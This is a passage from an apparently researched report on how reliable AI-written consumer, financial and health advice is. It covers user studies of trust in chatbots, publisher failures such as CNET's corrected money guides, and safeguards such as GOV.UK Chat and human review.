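Ten examples is a small sample, so participants were reasonable to give them less than full weight. But they saw every failure clearly marked, whereas a chatbot user may never find out that an answer was wrong.

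The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, but found no significant difference. If people react to advice in the same way, a chatbot that gets the ISA limit wrong won't lose much more trust than one that makes a mistake about inheritance tax.

### Good advice can get lost too

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial led by the University of Oxford, shows how much can go wrong in the exchange between a chatbot and its user. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios describing somebody's symptoms and asked them to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most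 meant a web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. The group without an assigned chatbot did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without an assigned chatbot.

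Part of the loss arose because users often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the real conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In the full trial, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

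The rest of the loss came from how participants chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants narrowed them down to an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. People with real symptoms might also describe them more fully than volunteers working from a script. But the trial gives a good reason not to assume that a chatbot will be as accurate with users as it is on tests.

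### Do warnings and links help?

Google and OpenAI both tell users to check important answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a similar warning on 400 people, along with other ways to make them more careful. Participants answered a question, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem.

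On logic questions from the US law school entrance test, people who saw bad advice stuck to their own answer 44% of the time without the reminder and 56% of the time with it. Those who saw the reminder were no less willing to accept good advice. On a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar, the reminder produced no reliable improvement in people's ability to separate good advice from bad. These participants had already worked out their own answer, whereas somebody who asks a chatbot about tax often has no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

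The researchers also point out that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer. Participants in the DRCF study felt more personally responsible for a bad decision after seeing a warning, and expected less of the company behind the tool.

Links had a modest effect in the Kim and colleagues experiment, while explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones:

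| What the AI's response contained | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Chatbots normally explain their answers, so the bottom row is closest to everyday use. It shows that people still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

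Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, against 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. People who clicked still got most of these questions wrong, although the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate.

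Chatbots sometimes link to pages that don't support their claims. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links increased people's trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or invented. Many people don't open the links, so a wrong link can still reassure them.

Marking the doubtful part of an answer worked better in a second SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, which highlighted in red any measurement the model had produced with a probability of 50% or less. For the pair of SUVs the AI tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting and 53% to 58% with it, mainly because more of them asked a follow-up question. But Bo and colleagues found that highlighting uncertain words did not significantly improve people's overall judgement of when to rely on the advice. Highlighting also can't mark a missing deadline, because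 there is no text to highlight.

### Who is least likely to notice

People usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they find it hard to recognise a wrong one, especially when it repeats a mistake they already believe.

The FCA classed about 21% of UK consumers as "uncritical" users, meaning they use AI at least monthly and trust it to admit when it doesn't know something or to avoid misleading them. Of these, 63% considered AI a reliable source of financial information, compared with 27% of other regular users.

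Many users also overestimate their protection. Only 40% of those surveyed knew that there is no formal route to redress if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot goes wrong. Among people who used AI for their finances, 41% chose a route that doesn't exist, such as complaining to the Financial Ombudsman Service, compared with 21% of everyone surveyed. People who expect compensation have less reason to check the advice.

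*AI Financial Advice* found that recommendations varied with the user's gender, financial literacy and experience of AI. People who know less about money don't necessarily get worse advice, but they are less likely to notice if they do.

Chatbots can also correct people's mistaken beliefs. For *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o the reasoning of finance professors about ten common misconceptions and had it address the one each participant held most strongly. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot starts without experts' correct answers or information about what the user has got wrong.

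Readers without that knowledge may judge advice by how it sounds. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 US adults financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community, keeping the recommendation and supporting facts the same. People preferred the planner's style even when the advice had no label identifying its source. Labelling advice as a planner's also made the source seem more knowledgeable, sometimes even when the text was written in another style.

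The experiment did not include wrong financial advice, so it can't show how often consumers miss a mistake because the advice sounds professional. But an AI system can write like a financial planner without having a planner's knowledge, and a publisher can publish the result under a trusted name.

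## What happened when publishers let AI write consumer guides?

Several well-known publishers ran AI-written guides with serious mistakes, often after telling readers that people had checked the text. The best-documented case is CNET, the US technology site, which corrected more than half of its AI-written money guides.

### CNET's 77 money guides

In November 2022, CNET's personal finance team, CNET Money, started using an in-house AI tool to draft short explainers with titles such as "How to Close A Bank Account". It published 77 of them in about two months. According to CNET, editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI drafts before publication. As described, this process involved much more human work than a quick look at a finished article.

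Readers were unlikely to realise any of this. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and CNET mentioned the AI tool only in an obscure description of that byline, according to Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles*. Gizmodo reported that an online marketer, Gael Breton, and another news site drew attention to the guides in January 2023. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, responded by making the disclosure more prominent and said that every story had been "reviewed, fact-checked and edited by an editor with topical expertise".

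One of the guides that Guglielmo highlighted in the same post explained compound interest. In Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023), the site that had helped to expose the guides listed three mistakes in this one. CNET then issued a correction of more than 160 words, which Vice printed in full. It covered five errors:

| Claim in the guide | Correct version |
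|---|---|
| $10,000 in an account paying 3% a year earns $10,300 in the first year | It earns $300 |
| A second savings example made the same mistake | The interest is $304.53 |
| A one-year certificate of deposit (CD), a fixed-term savings account, adds interest only once | Some one-year CDs add it monthly or daily |
| A $25,000 car loan at 4% costs a flat $1,000 a year in interest | The interest falls as the borrower repays the loan |
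| A savings account with a lower APR can beat one with a higher APY if it adds interest more often | The comparison should use APR for both accounts, because APY already includes the effect of compounding |

The $10,300 came from a correct calculation with the wrong label. The guide's formula for compound interest was, in standard notation,

balance = P × (1 + r/n)ⁿᵗ

where P is the deposit, r the yearly interest rate, n the number of times a year the bank adds interest, and t the number of years. With $10,000 at 3%, added once a year for one year, this gives 10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300. But that is the balance, which includes the saver's own $10,000. To get the interest, the saver has to subtract the deposit:

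interest earned = $10,300 − $10,000 = $300.

The guide therefore overstated the earnings by a factor of about 34. The second example matches an account that adds interest daily, which has a balance of $10,304.53, including $304.53 in interest.

An editor who only redid the sum would have got $10,300 and found nothing wrong. The mistake is in the word "earn", and to catch it the editor had to ask what the number measured. The Desk's *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors* questioned whether editors were really reviewing the stories or whether CNET had said so to placate its critics. The errors can't settle that. A reasonably careful reader could have missed this one, though it is harder to see how an editor with expertise in personal finance missed all five.

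The car loan error was less absurd but could have affected a real decision. Over the five-year loan mentioned in the correction, $1,000 a year in interest would come to $5,000. With equal monthly payments of about $460, the borrower would pay only about $2,625 in interest, because each payment reduces the balance that accrues interest. Futurism pointed out that the guide also obscured the useful fact that paying off such a loan faster saves interest.

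### What the audit found

CNET put a notice on nearly all of its 77 AI-written guides saying they were under review, then audited all of them. The Verge's *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories* reported corrections on 41 of the guides, or 53%.

Guglielmo wrote that a "small number" needed substantial correction and that several had minor problems, such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* notes that she didn't say how many fell into each group. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 41 guides could have cost a reader money. A transposed number also isn't always minor in a guide about money. If a savings rate of 4.5% appears as 5.4%, a saver with $10,000 will expect $90 a year too much.

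Some of the corrections had nothing to do with accuracy. In a handful of guides, CNET replaced what it called "phrases that were not entirely original". Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* mentions a guide to overdraft fees with wording nearly identical to an earlier Forbes Advisor article. The 53% is the share of guides that needed any kind of correction, and since copied wording doesn't make advice false, the share with a false statement must be somewhat lower unless the audit missed some.

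Guglielmo said the copying got through because either the editor had not used CNET's plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copied sentences. She said little about the factual errors beyond remarking that AI engines make mistakes just as humans do. CNET's press office likewise said that "humans make mistakes, too". Neither statement explains how the editors fact-checked a guide or how long they had to do it. Gizmodo found that CNET had published as many as 12 AI-written articles in one day.

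CNET also had a commercial reason to publish quickly. Its owner, Red Ventures, earned commission when readers followed links and signed up for financial products. The Verge cites industry estimates of about $250 for each new credit card customer, and a New York Times report of up to $900. A guide that ranked well in Google could earn this money even if it explained interest incorrectly. Futurism relays a claim from one unnamed person who attended a company meeting that Red Ventures knew before the launch that the tool copied text and made things up. CNET did not respond to the claim.

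The audit of 77 money guides may not have covered all of CNET's AI-written advice. On her last day, senior editor Rae Hodge emailed hundreds of colleagues to say that subscribers to a cybersecurity newsletter were getting unattributed AI-written content. According to The Verge, she wrote that some of the newsletters contained errors that "could cause direct harm to readers".

Red Ventures paused AI-written content on all its sites, including the money sites Bankrate and CreditCards.com. Guglielmo said CNET would resume once it was confident that the tool and its editing would prevent human and AI errors. According to MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*, the company improved the tool's plagiarism checks. It also added a score for how human the text sounded, partly to stop others from identifying it as AI-written, but that score does not make a guide more accurate.

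### Fact-checked advice about testosterone

A few weeks later Arena Group, which published Sports Illustrated and Men's Journal, made a similar promise about health advice. The first AI-written article in Men's Journal, "What All Men Should Know About Low Testosterone", gave advice on diet and suggested testosterone replacement therapy as a treatment. A note at the top said the editorial team had reviewed and fact-checked the article.

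Futurism showed the testosterone article to Bradley Anawalt, the chief of medicine at the University of Washington Medical Center, who found 18 errors. The article equated low blood testosterone with hypogonadism, a broader medical term. It also claimed links between diet, testosterone and psychological symptoms that Anawalt said the evidence did not support. He thought the text was close enough to the scientific literature to "have the ring of truth". That makes it harder for readers to check than the compound interest article, where common sense is enough to doubt the $10,300 figure.

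After Futurism contacted it, Arena rewrote much of the article. In a correction note, Arena admitted that the article had wrongly described the therapy as using "synthetic hormones" and wrongly called poor nutrition one of the most common causes of low testosterone. Arena also removed a claim about the health risks of milk but didn't mention this in the note, so people who had read the first version couldn't learn from the note that the claim was gone. It left many of Anawalt's other criticisms unaddressed.

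Arena replied that the AI tool had drawn only on old Men's Fitness articles by journalists, so the errors were theirs. It added that experts disagree about diagnosis and treatment. Arena may well be right about where the errors began, and one doctor's list is not conclusive. But Arena accepted that two statements were wrong, and it had told readers that its editors had fact-checked the article itself. MediaPost reports that the tool drew on 17 years of archives, and medical advice can change a good deal in that time.

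The company also said its AI test had made its workflow more than ten times as efficient. The magazine's staff page listed five people, two of them part-time. A team that small is unlikely to include a hormone specialist, and without one it would have struggled to do the review the note described.

### Articles from outside suppliers

Publishers also buy consumer advice from other companies, which can make it unclear who should check it. In November 2023 Futurism revealed that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by people who did not exist. One reviewer's portrait was for sale on a website of AI-generated headshots. The reviews came from a supplier called AdVon Commerce, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of failures kept by the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026). AdVon told Arena, the magazine's publisher, that humans had written and edited all of them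 and that it used software to detect AI-written text. Two people told Futurism that AI had written at least some of the content.

According to a disclaimer quoted by The Verge (2023), Sports Illustrated's editorial staff had no part in creating the reviews. A similar notice had appeared a month earlier on AdVon's articles for Reviewed, a consumer site owned by the newspaper group Gannett. Reviewed's staff accused their employer of publishing AI-generated text, but Gannett denied it.

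A former AdVon contractor told Dupré, who investigated the company for Futurism, that the job began as writing reviews for a few pennies a word. AdVon later had the contractor polish drafts from an AI system called MEL for even less. If that account is right, a person did go over the drafts, but mainly to improve the writing. PBS reported that Sports Illustrated removed the reviews and ended the partnership. All this evidence concerns who wrote the reviews, so it doesn't show how many of the products were bad or how many claims about them were false.

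In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that did not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance journalist, had used an AI agent to make the list for King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers. King Features said it banned the use of AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed it. The Sun-Times admitted that its editorial team had not reviewed the section containing the list before printing it.

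Looking up each title would have exposed the invented books. Buscaglia, King Features and the newspapers could all have done this, but each newspaper could reasonably have assumed that its supplier had. The harm to readers was small, at worst probably a wasted trip to a bookshop, but newspapers can buy health or money supplements in the same way. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia, and the Sun-Times now requires the editorial content it buys to meet its own standards and tells readers where that content comes from.

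An impostor can also get consumer advice published under a real expert's name. Ruth Jackson-Kirby, a freelance finance journalist, found that the money site FinanceBuzz had published articles under her byline that she had not written. Somebody had contacted the site from an email address similar to hers. The author page gave her true work history beside an AI-generated photograph of somebody else. FinanceBuzz took down the page and removed her name from the articles. A reader who had looked her up would have found a real specialist and been reassured.

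### Had anybody read it?

In August 2023 a Microsoft travel guide to Ottawa recommended the city's food bank as an attraction. According to The Verge, the guide listed it third, after the National War Memorial and ahead of an ice hockey game. CBS News quotes the guide's advice to tourists: "Consider going into it on an empty stomach." The guide also showed the Rideau River in a section about the Rideau Canal. The writer Paris Marx noticed the food bank listing, and Microsoft took the guide down.

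Microsoft blamed human error. In a statement reproduced by HKCERT (2023), a computer security centre in Hong Kong, it attributed the guide to "algorithmic techniques with human review" and not to an LLM. Nathan McAlone, a reporter at Insider, doubted that a human had reviewed the guide because Microsoft had published other travel articles with nonsensical passages. If Microsoft's account is correct, the guide isn't evidence of how accurate LLMs are, but the human review looks worse. Even a reviewer who didn't know Ottawa well enough to notice the wrong photograph should have noticed that the guide ​listed a food bank as a tourist attraction.

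The Belgian publisher of Elle and Marie Claire gave two different accounts of its review. In June 2025 the broadcaster VRT News found that much of both magazines' online output carried the bylines of invented journalists with AI-generated portraits. One of them, "Claire De Wilde", was credited with just under half of Marie Claire's articles in French that year. The articles now carry a notice that the editorial team reviewed and edited the AI text. But Tobitt quotes an executive who told VRT News that the articles "have not been editorially reviewed". Both statements could be true if staff reviewed the articles later. Readers who saw only the notice would have no reason to suspect that the publisher had ever skipped the review.

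Harper's Bazaar in the Netherlands published an AI-written list of the five best Dutch books of 2024. Thomas Heerma van Voss, who had written one of the books, noticed that the article got his plot wrong. He asked ChatGPT what his book was about and got a similar answer. The magazine corrected the article and put it back online without telling him whether AI had written it. It admitted using AI only after the broadcaster NOS asked, and said its guidelines did not allow it.

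An error in print doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the text. Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistake in a news article that the US newspaper group McClatchy produced with AI. McClatchy said its journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed that it was factual, although an editor changed it shortly after publication. It called the problem a lack of clarity about which witness had said what. Unlike the food bank error, a mistake like that is easy to miss.

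### Bigger volumes in 2026

CNET's tool produced 77 guides in two months. On 8 October 2026, the business news site Quartz published at least 52 articles under the name of one writer, Cris Tolomia. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, estimates Tolomia's output at about 20,000 words a day. The articles are mostly rewrites of other sources. Their topics range from stock market moves to the best dog breeds for children, so some are consumer advice.

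Spread over an eight-hour day, 52 articles leave

480 minutes ÷ 52 ≈ 9 minutes per article

to choose a subject, produce about 385 words and check them. That may be enough to compare a rewrite with the article it came from. It isn't enough to check the original article's claims as well, so any mistake there is likely to pass into the new one. Other staff might do some of the checking, and speed alone doesn't prove that the articles are wrong. But Tolomia's page on the site has no biography or email address, which makes it harder for a reader who spots a mistake to report it.

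Other companies have bought established sites and replaced their writers. Tobitt reports that Clickout Media, an agency that specialises in getting pages to rank in search engines, took over the gaming sites The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. It is thought to have dismissed up to 20 people. The sites then filled with AI-written articles about casinos, credited to invented writers with fake photographs and biographies.

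Some of the bylines were the names of real people. Ben Touati left Esports Insider in March 2026, and months later 28 casino articles appeared under his name on its German-language sites. He says he didn't write them, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline*. If any of those articles recommended a casino, readers would have thought the advice came from a journalist who had already lost his job at Esports Insider.

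Brown Brothers Media, which owns lifestyle and science sites including VegOut and Space Daily, also replaced dozens of writers with AI and published the results under false names. A Space Daily article from April 2026 began with the AI system's message to its operator, "Now I have all the verified sources I need," which anybody who read the first line before publication should have caught.

The company admitted that some of its writers and their credentials were fake, and said human editors were now responsible for reviewing and approving every article. Futurism, which exposed the network in September 2026, still found what looked like fully AI-written articles, including personal essays, under team bylines. The company has since reportedly stopped publishing, after Google apparently began showing its sites less often in search results.

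Ordinary newsrooms leave chatbot remarks in their articles too. In 2026 Tobitt recorded one about halfway down a Telegraph news story and another in a film article in Marie Claire Australia. An editor may have read the opening of those articles and skimmed the rest, but that doesn't explain what happened at Space Daily.

### Why the cases give no error rate

Outsiders exposed most of these failures. They included rival journalists, a marketer and a novelist who knew his own plot. The number of failures that become known therefore depends on three things:

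known failures = guides published × share with a serious error × chance that somebody notices and reports it.

A list of known failures doesn't show how often AI guides are seriously wrong. Ten known failures could come from 10,000 guides of which 1% are seriously wrong, if outsiders notice one bad guide in ten, or from 1,000 guides of which half are seriously wrong, if outsiders notice one in 50.

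Some mistakes are also much more likely to become public than others. People share a list of attractions that includes a food bank because it is funny. It took a senior doctor to list the errors about testosterone, and most magazine articles never get an expert reading. A guide that leaves out a tax deadline is even less likely to cause a scandal, because the reader who pays the penalty may not connect it with the guide. The lack of cases about missing deadlines is therefore not evidence that AI-written guides include the deadlines.

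Cases can take a long time to appear in Press Gazette's tracker. The Harper's Bazaar and Belgian cases both date from the first half of 2025, but they were missing from the version Tobitt had published by April 2026 and were added by October. Part of the tracker's growth during 2026 therefore reflects more thorough searching, so the number of entries can't show how fast the problem is growing.

A list of AI failures doesn't show how well people do the same work. The October version of the tracker includes an apparently invented art therapist whose advice appeared more than 30 times in outlets such as Forbes, Glamour and Tom's Guide, on subjects from retirement to the best wall colour for calming a dog. Journalists could have made the mistake of quoting her even if they wrote their articles without AI.

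CNET comes closest to giving an error rate because it checked all 77 guides, including the ones nobody had complained about. But it checked them only because another outlet had found mistakes. A publisher whose AI-written guides were nearly all correct would have had little reason to announce an audit, so 53% is probably higher than the typical publisher's rate at the time. The tool also dates from 2022, and a current model would be unlikely to confuse a balance with the interest on it.

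For CNET's own guides, on the other hand, the figure may be too low. CNET carried out the audit itself and, having missed the errors the first time, may have missed some again. It also published no comparable audit of the explainers its staff wrote without AI, so nobody knows how many of those needed correcting.

Nor does the 53% reveal how much the editors contributed, since CNET released no count of the errors in the original AI drafts.

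## What safeguards have publishers tried, and did they work?

Publishers have tried to control AI errors at every stage, from rules on how staff may use AI to corrections after publication. Few have released figures that show whether these safeguards work. The best-documented system is a UK government chatbot that answers only from official guidance. Its makers raised its accuracy from 76% to 90% in their own tests, but tax specialists who tried it afterwards still found serious mistakes.

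### Rules about what AI may write

CNET changed its rules on AI in June 2023, after auditing its AI-written money guides. It promised that AI would not write complete stories or do hands-on product testing, according to MediaPost's *CNET Issues Guidelines, Saying It Will Not Write Entire Articles With AI*. Engadget's *CNET's new guidelines for AI journalism met with union pushback* described this as the end of stories written by CNET's in-house tool. But CNET still planned to explore using AI to sort data, outline stories and generate explanatory content, according to Roush (2023) in *CNET overhauls AI policy and updates past stories*.

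The new rules would have allowed the faulty guide to compound interest because it was explanatory content. CNET said editors had outlined and expanded such guides, so AI hadn't written them entirely either. CNET also promised, as it had in January, that people would fact-check and edit AI-written explanations. It is hard to see which of the new rules would have prevented the same failure.

Under a later version of CNET's policy, AI-written content must come from the company's own data or earlier articles, or else go through a careful fact-check by an editor. Read literally, this lets an old CNET article take the place of a fact-check, although a person must still edit the text. That would be risky for money advice, since the rules may have changed after CNET published the article.

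Other publishers set different limits on AI. The New York Times lets staff use it for tasks such as brainstorming headlines but treats the published article as a "red line", according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. Ethical Consumer's *ECRA AI Policy* (2026) commits the British publisher to prioritising human-led research and writing. The Wall Street Journal, by contrast, lets its opinion authors use AI in their writing without disclosing it, according to Harrison Dupré's *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (2026).

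A ban works only if writers follow it. Tobitt reports that the Australian news site Crikey withdrew a series of four articles in 2026 because the writer had used ChatGPT while editing them, against the site's strict policy. No one raised concerns until all four had been published. According to Press Gazette, Toby Walsh, an AI professor, was the first to do so, on LinkedIn.

AI errors can also get into articles that people write, which a rule against AI-written articles wouldn't cover. Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled* quotes a reporter for the technology site Ars Technica who had used AI only to prepare notes. ChatGPT paraphrased a blogger's words, and the reporter, who was ill and in a hurry, used the paraphrases as quotations without comparing them with the blog. A consumer journalist could make the same mistake by asking a chatbot for the current ISA limits and putting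 them, unchecked, into a guide the journalist wrote.

### A chatbot confined to official guidance

A publisher can restrict the sources AI draws on instead of restricting what it may write. GOV.UK Chat takes its answers only from guidance on the UK government's website. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the software first blocks inappropriate messages and sorts the rest into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance can answer. It then searches for sections of guidance that match the meaning of the question, favouring current and authoritative pages. An LLM writes an answer from those sections and cites them, or gives a partial answer if the guidance covers only part of the question. A second filter checks the text before the user sees it.

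The results appear in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools did the marking, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content. Many of the failed answers dealt with only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to the answers it gave, then

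share of questions answered accurately = 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79.

Of every 100 such questions, about 79 would get an accurate answer, 9 a flawed one and 12 no answer. For someone asking about tax, no answer is usually better than a flawed one, because they know to look elsewhere.

Restricting GOV.UK Chat to official pages can't explain its improvement by itself, because the early version that experts marked for the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) already took its material from GOV.UK. The service credits the improvement to its data scientists and better models. It also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular AI assistants on questions about government, but those assistants may differ in their models and instructions as well as their sources. The service would have to test the same model with and without the restriction to measure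 its effect.

LITRG, the British tax group, tried the chatbot in May 2026 and found it less than 90% accurate, though LITRG asked far fewer questions and only about tax. In LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the chatbot gave a full and useful answer when asked whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it answered that no capital gains tax would arise. The rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

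LITRG also asked whether somebody with a £33,000 pension had to repay their winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating bills. The chatbot answered no, which is right only if the person's total taxable income, including anything besides the pension, stays below the £35,000 threshold. The answer also suggested checking the threshold, but a reader might stop at "No". The Digital Service had already enabled the chatbot to ask clarifying questions, and one about other income would have settled the matter.

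According to LITRG, the designers intended the chatbot only to point people to guidance, not to give advice. In its pilot on financial definitions, the FCA similarly instructed the model not to give financial advice "under any circumstances". Such limits are hard to apply because an answer of "no" is advice to a pensioner deciding whether to pay money back, even if the designers call it something else.

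### A chatbot built on product tests

Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, offers a chatbot called AskCR. Its *Making Conversation* describes every AskCR answer as grounded in the work of Consumer Reports' own testers, researchers and journalists. According to Consumer Reports' *A Responsible Approach to Generative AI Development*, staff checked an early version in 2024 by asking it almost 400 questions before each release, and experts graded every answer by hand as "pass", "fail" or "needs clarification". Some questions were about products that Consumer Reports doesn't test, such as guns, because AskCR still needed to answer them sensibly.

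The tests exposed faults that a user would struggle to notice. For a while, AskCR's filters failed and the chatbot could give dangerous information. It also answered a question about motor oil from the LLM's training instead of the Consumer Reports article on the subject. That answer may have been correct, but it wasn't Consumer Reports' advice. A chatbot built on checked material therefore may not always use it.

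AskCR had trouble comparing products, as ordinary chatbots did in Product.ai's test, so its engineers split each comparison into several simpler questions. It also made more errors after asking shoppers about their preferences, and the team held that feature back for more work. But chatbots that don't ask questions tend to miss the facts that good advice depends on.

AskCR now includes a safeguard that is closer to a fixed template. Its answers can include product cards showing ratings from the organisation's laboratory tests. If the software copies a rating directly from the database, the LLM can't misstate it, though it can still recommend an unsuitable product. According to Consumer Reports' *Two Million Questions in AskCR*, people had asked two million questions within about two years of the June 2024 launch. But Consumer Reports gives no pass rate for its tests of AskCR in any of these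 accounts, so a shopper can't tell whether AskCR gets 70% of answers right or 99%.

### A failed test that didn't stop the launch

Before launching an AI product that turns its reporting into personalised podcasts, The Washington Post had testers mark each script as publishable or not. Tani (2025) reports in *‘Iterate through’* that between 68% and 84% of scripts failed across three rounds. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so these figures probably overstate the share with serious faults. Even so, the Post concluded in its own review that small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much without adding risk.

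The product team recommended going ahead anyway, with a notice that the tool could make errors, and the podcasts launched in December 2025. Four employees described faults ranging from mispronounced words to invented quotes. A spokesperson replied that the product was still in beta testing. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that the newspaper planned to continue.

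The test worked as a measurement, because it found the problem before the public did. But it didn't protect listeners, since managers were free to launch after a bad result. The notice was a weak substitute, because people in experiments have often accepted wrong answers from AI systems they knew could be mistaken.

### Promises that a person will check

Several consumer organisations promise that humans will check whatever AI produces. Which? lets its researchers, writers and editors use AI to produce "more and better content", while keeping human expertise at the core of its advice. It wrote in the trade magazine InPublishing that it thoroughly checks all AI outputs and that a human creates the content it publishes. In Australia, CHOICE promises to verify AI outputs before publication. None of these statements includes a figure for how many mistakes the checks find or miss, though both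 organisations have tested other companies' AI tools and so would know how to measure this.

Some policies exempt chatbot answers from prior editorial review. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), a model text from a US journalism institute, commits journalists to "strive to verify" the AI-made content that readers see, but it allows chatbot answers without prior review if the tool has clear safeguards, verified material and regular monitoring by editors. A newspaper could follow this policy and still give readers tax advice that no editor had seen.

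Citizens Advice, a UK network of advice charities, has an AI tool called Caddy. According to Stanford Law School, a supervisor must review every response Caddy generates, and clients must always speak to a human. SCVO's *Building Caddy, an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025) describes the process. An adviser sends Caddy a question, Caddy drafts a response from trusted sources such as GOV.UK, and a supervisor reviews it before the adviser receives it and talks to the client.

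*Caddy*, a page from the UK government's technology department (DSIT), reports initial findings from a randomised trial of this process. In the trial, 80% of responses were good enough to go to advisers without revision. Drafting and review together took about four minutes, compared with an average of 10.7 seconds for an unreviewed answer from GOV.UK Chat. Advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times more likely to resolve the client's problem.

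The other 20% of responses are the best argument for having a supervisor, since they would otherwise have gone to advisers unchanged, though some may only have needed clearer wording. The 80% is not an accuracy rate, because it would include any response with a mistake that the supervisor overlooked.

The Daily Beast, a US political tabloid, tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails. One error is weak evidence of how often the system failed. But a news summary should be easier to check than a savings guide, because a reviewer can compare it with the original story and doesn't need to look for missing tax rules.

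In February 2026 the Baltimore Sun published two political articles with a notice that an AI tool had generated them. According to The Objective's *When The Baltimore Sun can’t get journalists to lower their standards*, the newspaper claimed to have reviewed both, yet one twice called Donald Trump the "former president" while he was in office. The mistake may have come from training text written between his two terms. Catching it required no expertise, and the newspaper's union pointed it out online. Shen (2026) reports in *Union denounces AI-generated news stories* that management predicted more such articles.

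### Human oversight in union contracts

A publisher can usually change its own AI policy without anyone's agreement, but it can't change a union contract alone. The contract at Politico, a US political news company, requires 60 days' notice and negotiation before management introduces AI tools that significantly affect journalists' jobs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that an arbitrator, a private judge for contract disputes, found that Politico had broken these rules with two tools.

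The first tool posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage without human editing. The arbitrator found factual errors and missing context, which Politico had not corrected. The second, Report Builder, produced 500-word policy reports for subscribers with no editorial review, and the arbitrator found "glaring errors" in them. Report Builder worked from Politico's own archive, according to MediaPost's *AI Fail*, so its failures are further evidence that AI output needs checking even when the sources are good.

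This account comes mainly from the union, which had an interest in presenting the ruling as a broad victory, but Politico did agree to shut down both tools. *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools* dates the union's first complaints to August 2024 and the ruling to 26 November 2025, about 15 months later. A contract can force a publisher to stop using a tool, but many people may read the tool's errors before then.

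The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the union at the New York Times proposed requiring human oversight of all AI use. In April 2026, management struck out or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including that one. The newspaper's "red line" on AI-written articles therefore remained a company policy that management could relax without the union's agreement.

### Do labels change readers' trust?

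Many publishers that use AI label the content and promise readers that it has been reviewed. In 2024, for example, Gannett put AI-written bullet points at the top of some USA Today articles. MediaPost's *Gannett Tries AI In Bullet-Point Article Summaries* quotes the disclaimer that a journalist reviewed the points before publication.

An experiment could test the effect of a "reviewed by a human" label by showing randomly chosen readers the same guide with and without it. Publishers' experience is weaker evidence, because readers react to much more than the label. According to CJR, the US local news site Cleveland.com uses AI to draft some articles so that reporters can spend more time gathering information. Each of these articles carries a note that staff reviewed it. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the note did little to calm the backlash after the editor defended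 the practice in a column. But many critics objected to taking writing away from reporters, which a promise of accuracy couldn't address.

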